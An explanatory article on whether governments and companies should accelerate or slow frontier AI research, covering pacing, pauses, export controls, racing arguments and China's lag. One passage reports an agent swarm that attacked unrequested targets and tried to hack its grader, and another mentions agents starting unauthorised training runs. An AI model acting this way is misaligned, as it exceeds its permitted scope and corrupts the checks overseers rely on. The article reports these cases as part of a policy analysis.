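# Racing or Restraint: Whether Governments and Companies Should Accelerate or Slow AI Research

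## What it means to accelerate or restrain AI research

Governments and companies can speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by supplying money, chips and electricity and granting permits, or slow it down by limiting training, use or release. Whether to speed it up or slow it down became one of the main disputes in AI policy in 2026. The dispute centers on a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. People who want to accelerate point to medicine, economic growth and the rivalry between the United States and China, while those who want restraint fear that AI will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it.

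Both sides use their terms loosely. "Slowdown" can mean that one company delays a finished product's release by a month, or that a treaty permanently bans a whole class of systems. A sound argument against the treaty may not apply to the delay.

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text, code and images through the network and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the numbers to favour whatever scored well. Both stages use compute, the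 computing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. According to Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a note from an investment manager, recent models improved in large part because developers used more compute for these stages and for models that work through a problem in several steps. Chips and data centres are also the easiest things for outsiders to count, subsidise or withhold, which is why so many policies to accelerate or restrain AI research target them.

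Before releasing a finished model, a company tests it and its own staff use it, above all for programming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at the major AI companies. To release a model, a company sells access to it or, in the case of open models, publishes the network itself for anyone to run. Rivals can then train their own models on the stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Distillation is a main channel of fast-following, which means advancing cheaply by learning from a leader's models, methods, data or published results.

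Alignment means getting an AI system to act reliably as its developers intend. Training makes this hard because it rewards whatever the grader measures, and a model can score well in ways its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. Tests catch some of this behavior, but they show how a model acts while being tested, and developers also need to know how it will act when the stakes are real.

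Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, each of which speeds up research on the next. It comes in degrees and counts as "full" only when no human takes part. At the end of November 2026, Amodei's view was that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but could become able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same article cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Some of the worry is about supervision. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers continue to understand how their systems are trained and tested even as agents take over the work, and that they have tools to catch an agent starting a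 training run without permission.

### The options, and what each one slows

| Option | What it speeds or slows | Lever | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised racing | Speeds frontier capabilities | Public money, permits, power supply, chips, lighter rules | Governments, through companies |
| Leaving the market alone | Nothing by design; competition sets the pace | No special support and no special limits | Companies, while governments abstain |
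| Differential development | Speeds protective technologies relative to dangerous ones | Grants, staff and compute for safety, security and defence | Governments, charities, companies |
| Release delay | Slows public access; development continues inside the company | Holding back a finished model | A company, or a regulator that approves releases |
| Pacing | Slows the growth of capabilities without halting it | Waiting periods, safety checkpoints, limits on the rate of progress | Companies alone or together, governments |
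| Pause | Halts training or development of more capable models, for a set time or until conditions are met | Suspending training runs; a moratorium | Companies, governments, groups of states |
| Permanent ban | Ends work on a class of system for good | Statute or treaty | Legislatures, groups of states |

Acceleration is policy meant to make AI capabilities advance faster. It does not require government spending. A government that repeals safety rules because it thinks they hold the industry back is accelerating AI, not leaving the market alone. The industry still moves quickly under a neutral government because competing companies push each other, and a government that does nothing accepts the resulting pace.

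The difference between pacing and a pause causes the most confusion. Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises a version that uses checkpoints. A model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. If a developer never produced that evidence, the checkpoint would become a pause for that developer. The two policies have different defaults, since work continues under pacing unless a check fails, while a pause lasts until somebody shows that work may resume.

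Pauses also vary widely in length. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems that would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe. According to the paper, this might take decades of research, so the Halt is a pause by definition but close to a ban in practice. Bans can also be conditional. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support. Strictly speaking, this is a pause on one class of system. The letter drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The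 American senator Bernie Sanders goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently. His bill, as described in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), would also pause work on other advanced systems until new safety regulations exist.

### Slowing now, and being able to slow later

Whether to slow AI now is a different question from whether to fund research that would make slowing it possible later, but people often answer the second as if it were the first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separates the two by distinguishing the Halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure the world would need to halt on demand. The paper acknowledges that there may be no consensus for a Halt, but maintains that the ability to stop should be uncontroversial.

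Many people want the means to slow AI development to be built but oppose using them, at least for now. In his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that until the Hugging Face attack he opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the tools were poor and it was too early, but already wanted the groundwork laid. He also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who does not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown will be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. They reason that agreements and methods of verification (checking from outside that a company or state keeps to a limit on AI development) take years to prepare, so anyone who waits until a slowdown is needed will not have them ready in time.

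Calling it "uncontroversial" to build a way to slow AI is still too strong. Someone certain that nobody should ever slow AI has no reason to fund it, and someone who expects governments to abuse it has a reason to stop anyone from building it. thezvi himself notes that some critics see international tyranny in any groundwork for a deal, whatever the deal contains. These objections are about the cost and misuse of the mechanism, and they need separate answers from objections to a slower pace today.

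### Three cases that strain the definitions

Chip export controls are the hardest policy to classify as acceleration or restraint. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, though in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell one powerful chip to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The controls aim to slow Chinese developers. They don't require American companies to wait, and may even speed up American work if chips that would have gone abroad stay at home. They therefore affect the lead, meaning how many months one country's or company's best models are ahead of a rival's. People who want to win the race will support the controls for that reason alone. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, wants a slower race but also supports them, because he thinks they would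 strengthen the American bargaining position if Washington ever sought an AI treaty with China. Whether the controls serve speed or caution overall depends on what the leader later does with the lead.

Safety research that also makes models more useful is hard to classify as acceleration or restraint. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer, came in good part from researchers worried about alignment, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT. Mowshowitz argues that companies underinvest in alignment even judged by their own interests. Moving staff there might slightly reduce raw capability, but he would expect wider use and more sales in return. If he is right, caution can be profitable, but the sales would also fund compute for the next model. Differential development concerns relative speed, so a safety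 project qualifies only if it advances protection more than it advances the dangers, after counting what the extra revenue buys. Calling a project safety research doesn't establish this, and for many projects it may be impossible to know in advance.

The last case is a company that delays release but keeps training. By the definitions above, this is only a release delay. The industry looks slower to the public, but the company's best internal model keeps improving, and staff who use it for AI research can use it to help build its successor. The delay may also slow rivals, who cannot distil the model without querying it, and this can extend the leader's advantage.

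A company can hold back several parts of its work separately, as Anthropic's announcements of late 2026 show. The Straits Times lists a pause in the general release of new frontier models, a postponement of one model's full internal deployment, and a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training the next one. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The pause in general release is a release delay. The 14-day wait is pacing, aimed at recursive self-improvement, and so is the postponed internal deployment to the extent that it keeps the model out of research. The late start to pre-training is, strictly speaking, a short pause of one stage of work at one company. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models", which went well beyond what the company had announced.

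### The debate from 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, who launched xAI the same year. No leading company announced a pause in response. Amodei later judged that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones and so nobody could say what to do with the extra time.

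The letter did advance the debate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from later in 2023, tied pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, a link it found missing from calls for a general moratorium. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That November the British government held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Kleinman (2026) recalls in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that the summit focused on the gravest threats from the most powerful AI.

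In 2025 the emphasis shifted to competitiveness. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and that July the White House issued an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart dropped the word "safety" to become CAISI, a centre for AI testing and standards, which was renamed CAISSI in 2026.

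In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). On 28 July, days after news of the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next day. Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces found 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, about a tenth of Anthropic's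 workforce and far smaller shares of the other two; xAI was absent. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, complained that it understated the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than the statement, telling reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

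By late September Altman, Amodei, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all said they supported some slowing. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) found no shared plan among them, and reported that some smaller companies feared a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*, 2026). That same month he and the heads of the largest companies signed an accord that rests mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

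Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Proposals before the new Congress, which sits from January 2027, range from compulsory "kill switches" to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Amodei has also published his own principles for AI laws. In a September poll reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In the first days of December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) discusses that choice of model and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the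 original freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

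## The case for racing to lead

People who want the United States to race often shorten their argument to a slogan about beating China. The full argument has four premises:

1. Whoever leads in advanced AI gains a large and lasting military and economic advantage.
2. The world will be less free, or less safe, if a rival gains that advantage.
3. If the leader slows down, the rival takes the lead.
4. Government acceleration widens the lead.

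The argument requires all four premises. If leads do not last, for instance, it matters much less who holds one in a given year. The third premise depends on how close China is and whether it would slow down too. The others concern what a lead is worth, who can be trusted with it and what governments can do to extend it.

### How the racers make the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He compares a country that has superintelligence to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligence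 could create a similar gap quickly, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI could then decide a war.

This claim depends on how much AI speeds up military technology. If AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, a two-year lead equals 20 years at the old pace. If AI only doubles the pace, the same lead equals four years, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner expects the larger speedup. He even thinks the leader could disarm a nuclear power by using better sensors to find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its missiles.

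Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to fear a rival's victory, freedom and safety. A dictator with an obedient robotic army and police force would no longer need to worry about coups or revolts, so his rule could become permanent. Aschenbrenner says he wants a political system that can correct its mistakes because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he does not base his argument on having better values than China. On safety, he argues that a two-year lead would let the democracies stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they controlled their systems, while a two-month lead would not. He therefore wants to race now partly so that the winner can slow down later. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Once American victory was certain, he would have the United States offer China non-interference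 and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed the government programme that best fits this argument. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Congress would authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Aschenbrenner had likewise predicted that superintelligence would become America's "most important national defense project", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold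 Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

The Trump administration relies more on economic arguments. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by predicting that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. On this view, a country wins by getting the rest of the world to use its chips, cloud services and models. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, defends the same view at length and calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint". It wants American companies to win foreign customers on price and quantity as well as performance.

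Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a critique by two law professors, quotes both men. It also quotes the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, warning that a country behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

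### What American acceleration consists of

Trump first revoked Biden's AI safety order, then told officials to change policies that might hold AI back. The Action Plan followed, with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025). On the day of its release, Trump signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. Besides deregulation, the plan covers evaluations of models, biosecurity and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model), according to a summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

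In November 2025 Trump also committed federal data and computing to AI, in an order that compared the new effort to the Manhattan Project (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets in a single AI platform that would also automate experiments (White House, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2025). The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

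Although both draw the same comparison, the Commission wanted the government to pay for a race to AGI itself, whereas Genesis mostly applies AI to science. Applying AI this way could strengthen the economy and the armed forces without putting the best American model further ahead of its rivals.

The latest addition is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in Trump's words. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the remit covers far more than systems that exceed human ability. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and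 the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement came days after the companies signed their voluntary White House accord.

### Does the best model bring a lasting advantage?

A country can have the best model and use it badly. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that national power comes from putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and transport, and that models close to the frontier are good enough for most of this. It draws on Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* to argue that spreading a technology widely usually brings more benefit than small gains in performance. China may already be ahead in adopting AI. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the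 world combined, and in a 2025 survey 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States.

The robots show that China automates factories quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it will adopt frontier models quickly. Most factory robots don't run on those models, which may be harder to adopt in an office or laboratory than on a production line. The trust figures are more direct evidence about adoption, since workers and customers who distrust a system will avoid it.

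The administration's supporters can accept most of this. American Global Strategies, a consultancy, already treats adoption as half of the race, so it disagrees with Klaassen and McDonald mainly about how to achieve it. Klaassen and McDonald would earn the public's trust through outside testing and protections for workers, while the consultancy would rely on light regulation, cheap products and exports.

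Aschenbrenner answers differently because the advantage he describes does not depend on widespread adoption. A company could run its automated researchers in its own data centres, and he suggests that the first superintelligent systems might cripple a rival's military by hacking before anyone had deployed them widely. If he is right, earlier technologies, which people had to install and learn to use, are a poor guide to AI.

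Leads in AI have been short so far. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Competitors can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models. They acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas much knowledge about AI spreads through published papers, model outputs and researchers who change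 jobs.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures probably overstate how much the gap has narrowed. Strong models score near the top of an easy test whatever their real differences, and casual users may not notice a gap that matters in research or hacking. The figures also predate models released in 2026.

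Aschenbrenner agrees that knowledge leaks, but he blames poor security and wants the companies to tighten it drastically before China steals their methods. That is hard to reconcile with the administration's strategy of winning the global market, since a company that sells its best model around the world gives every rival a chance to distil it.

A lead can also survive leaks. A follower who copies each advance after four months stays four months behind as long as the leader keeps advancing. A four-month lead has little military value when progress is at an ordinary pace, but it could have a great deal if recursive self-improvement made each month's progress much larger than the last. Arbel and Tokson accept this as one potential case for a durable lead. They doubt that progress will accelerate this way, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI still needs chips and electricity,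 however clever its methods. China might do well on electricity, since by Aschenbrenner's own account it built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with either view. Doubling the pace of research once would not turn a short lead into a long one. The case for racing depends on the speed-up compounding, with each generation of models accelerating research by more than the last.

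Even if a country's lead grows quickly, there is no obvious point at which it has won. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win permanently only by disabling its rival, whether through conquest, destruction or a threat grave enough to force submission. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is meant to avoid this, but China would accept it only if it believed it could not win. A government that saw itself approaching that position would have a reason to attack first, and Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". Arbel and Tokson also doubt that AI could neutralise China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to any network. This is a good objection to relying on hacking, but it does not address the drones and sensors Aschenbrenner describes, which remain speculative.

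### Can the winner be trusted with it?

A country that wins the race might still lose control of the AI it built. Some people who want to win acknowledge this risk. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI while warning that existential risks remain "for any winner". Arbel and Tokson compare the race to running at a brick wall, since nobody can yet reliably align even today's models.

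The other danger is that the winner keeps control and abuses it. This concentration-of-power objection can draw on Aschenbrenner's own account of an AI dictatorship, because the mechanism he describes isn't specific to China. Leaders everywhere depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials who can leak or resign, and workers who can strike. A president with obedient machines needs far fewer of these people, and the constitution then protects citizens only if someone can still stop the machines. The head of an AI company could gain similar power without being elected.

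A single national project might make this worse, since it would put the strongest system under one secret chain of command. Leaving the work to several companies spreads the power, but those companies race each other. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that anyone would struggle to resist the temptation to use such power, and he places his hope in the American system of checks and balances. Those checks rely on people who can refuse orders, and the technology he describes would replace many of those people.

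Advocates of racing reply that an American lead should be judged against a Chinese one. The United States has elections, courts and a free press that might restrain the winner, while China's leaders face nothing equivalent. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks it makes no difference who leads, but it doesn't settle how much danger is worth accepting for an American lead.

A small calculation shows why that matters. Give a score of 1 to a world in which the United States leads and keeps control of its AI, *v* to a world in which China does, and 0 to a world in which the leader loses control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that racing raises the chance of an American lead from 60% to 80% but also raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 15%. Then:

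- restraint is worth 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*)
- racing is worth 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*)

Racing is the better choice only if *v* is below about 0.52, meaning that a Chinese-led world would be worth no more than about half as much as an American-led one. If the prospect of abuse at home cuts the American-led world's score to 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.37.

Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption that racing makes losing control more likely, because he thinks a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work. If racing left the risk unchanged, it would be the better choice even if a Chinese-led world were only slightly worse. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader eventually uses some of that time for safety work, and Hegseth's ranking of the risks suggests the leader would not.

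### What government adds to private money

Public funding is small. The Commission named no figure for its Manhattan-style programme. Scientific American noted that the Genesis order set no budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. The earlier National Security Commission on AI had called for $32 billion in non-defence AI research by the 2026 fiscal year. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) put the actual investment at about a tenth of that.

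Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, according to figures Abiri cites. If the US government doubled its roughly $3 billion in AI funding and gave all the new money to AI companies, it would add about 3% to the American private total. Some of that money would pay for work the companies were going to do anyway. The American lead over China also narrowed in 2024 despite the advantage in private investment. Supporters of racing can fairly answer that the lead would have narrowed sooner without that investment, but this gives little reason to expect much from a slightly larger total.

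Governments control some things that companies can't easily buy. American Global Strategies says the main obstacle to new data centres is permits, because power plants and transmission lines wait years for approval even when investors are ready to fund them. Faster approvals could release far more private spending than a subsidy would. Federal scientific data and help against foreign spies are also hard to get elsewhere. A DX rating has limited use, at least at first, because it moves AI companies to the front of the queue for equipment without increasing the supply.

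Frazier and Rozenshtein want the government to fund research on understanding and testing AI, which companies neglect in favour of more profitable work. Their example is the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives university researchers computing power and data. It supported more than 600 projects in a two-year pilot, but private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar it receives. They also cite the nearly $1 billion Congress spent on joint research with industry when American chipmakers fell behind Japan. Their case for racing overlaps with the case for safety, because hospitals and armies will hesitate to use systems that nobody can explain or control.

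Current policy is inconsistent. The administration cut about a third of the staff of the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, but now plans to hire more than 300 people. American Global Strategies complains that the United States makes it hard for foreign researchers to come and stay. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on a personal blog, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have so far been more accurate than his political ones. He expected the government to tighten security as AI improved, but it has loosened export controls and encouraged commercial deals.

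Lighter rules widen the lead only if the existing ones slow companies down much. Abiri doubts that they do, and argues that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is loose, since a rule on exhaust fumes creates demand for a cleaner product, while a safety test may only take time. The companies' complaint about following many different state laws is also plausible. Records of how many weeks and staff each rule requires would be more useful than either argument.

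Leaks make racing to lead less effective. If a rival country copies American advances within months, it gains part of every American speedup, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner while the gap between them stays about the same.

### Is "the race" a story that serves industry?

Some critics think the race is largely a story that powerful people find useful. Arbel and Tokson call it a "convenient alibi" for companies that neglect safety. Abiri writes that it frees companies from oversight and gives politicians a simple story, citing Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a critique of race rhetoric. His best evidence comes from the companies' submissions to the government in 2025, before the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.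 Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

Individuals have interests as well. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner founded an AGI investment fund alongside his essay. Business leaders praised the Action Plan when it came out, in statements collected by the American Presidency Project. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, welcomed the plan's clear mission "to win the AI race" and its removal of roadblocks.

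The argument for racing can benefit the companies that make it and still be true. Better evidence that it is an excuse would be that companies use it only when it suits them. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, which suggests that large technology firms could use this argument well before the current race. But OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the government to develop the ability to test powerful models, which could delay them, and in 2026 several of the same executives called for some slowing. Those calls weaken the view that companies talk about a race only to avoid limits, unless smaller companies are right that a freeze would benefit the leaders.

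The belief extends beyond people who profit from it, though how far is unclear. Schumer and a unanimous bipartisan commission shared it. Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, where regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept their censorship rules and security assessments. He admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial. Chinese spending and internal plans would be better evidence of whether Beijing is racing towards AGI or mainly trying to spread AI through its economy.

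Proving that the story of an AI race began as lobbying would not settle what to do now. Arbel and Tokson point out that a race can become real because people believe in it. If each government treats the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, the two end up racing whatever they first intended. Supporters of racing would then be right that a competitor exists, even though American policy helped to create it, as critics say.

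## Whether China would overtake a slower United States

China would overtake a slower United States only if its developers kept up their present speed while American developers slowed down. But part of China's speed comes from copying American models, so an American slowdown may also slow China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, considered only the size of the American lead when he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

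### How far behind Chinese models are

The most widely used estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from Epoch AI, a research group. It combines scores from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. American companies built every frontier model during that period.

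People who think China has caught up often cite a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. War on the Rocks traces the figure to the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes and showed a 17% gap in 2023. Such percentages don't convert directly into a lead in months. When the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the best American model scored about 17% higher on an average of tests, yet a Western model had reached GLM-5.2's level only four months earlier.

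That comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, which also explains why the four-month figure probably understates China's lag. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the published tests, perhaps unintentionally. An American government study found a similar gap.

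The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares only the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. It found the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. Across all skills, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but how far open-weight models trail closed ones is not a direct measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

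By late November the gap seemed to be growing. On an index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so the new scoring may explain some of the wider gap. Developers' own statements don't help much either. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening, but by June he was telling Elon Musk that China would match the American frontier sooner than Musk expected.

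All these estimates date a model from its public release. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to Epoch's seven because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are the author's personal estimate. Nine months is a reasonable working figure for the true US lead, though anything from six to 12 would fit the evidence.

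### How China follows

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is probably the most important channel. American companies teach their models new skills largely by trial and error, and now use more than half their compute for it, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation lets a follower skip much of this work. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

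In September 2026 three American security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), resellers known as "transfer stations" hide where requests come from, and pools of paid accounts spread the traffic so that no single account exceeds its limit. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim that it spent only $5.6 million on training, because that figure leaves out the value of the data it took. The Chinese government rejects the accusations, and Moonshot attributes its Kimi K3 model's performance to its own design changes.

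CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation also frees scarce Chinese compute for other uses, because the American company's computers generate the training data. Once one Chinese company's model has learned a skill, other Chinese companies can distil it from that model.

The gains from distillation are limited. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, estimates that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but probably not a tenfold one. Smaller models also retain less of what they copy. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, and the copies Ho lists scored from 62.1% down to 33.8% as they got smaller. A developer also still needs its own trial-and-error training to make a model reliable across many tasks.

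China can follow through other channels too:

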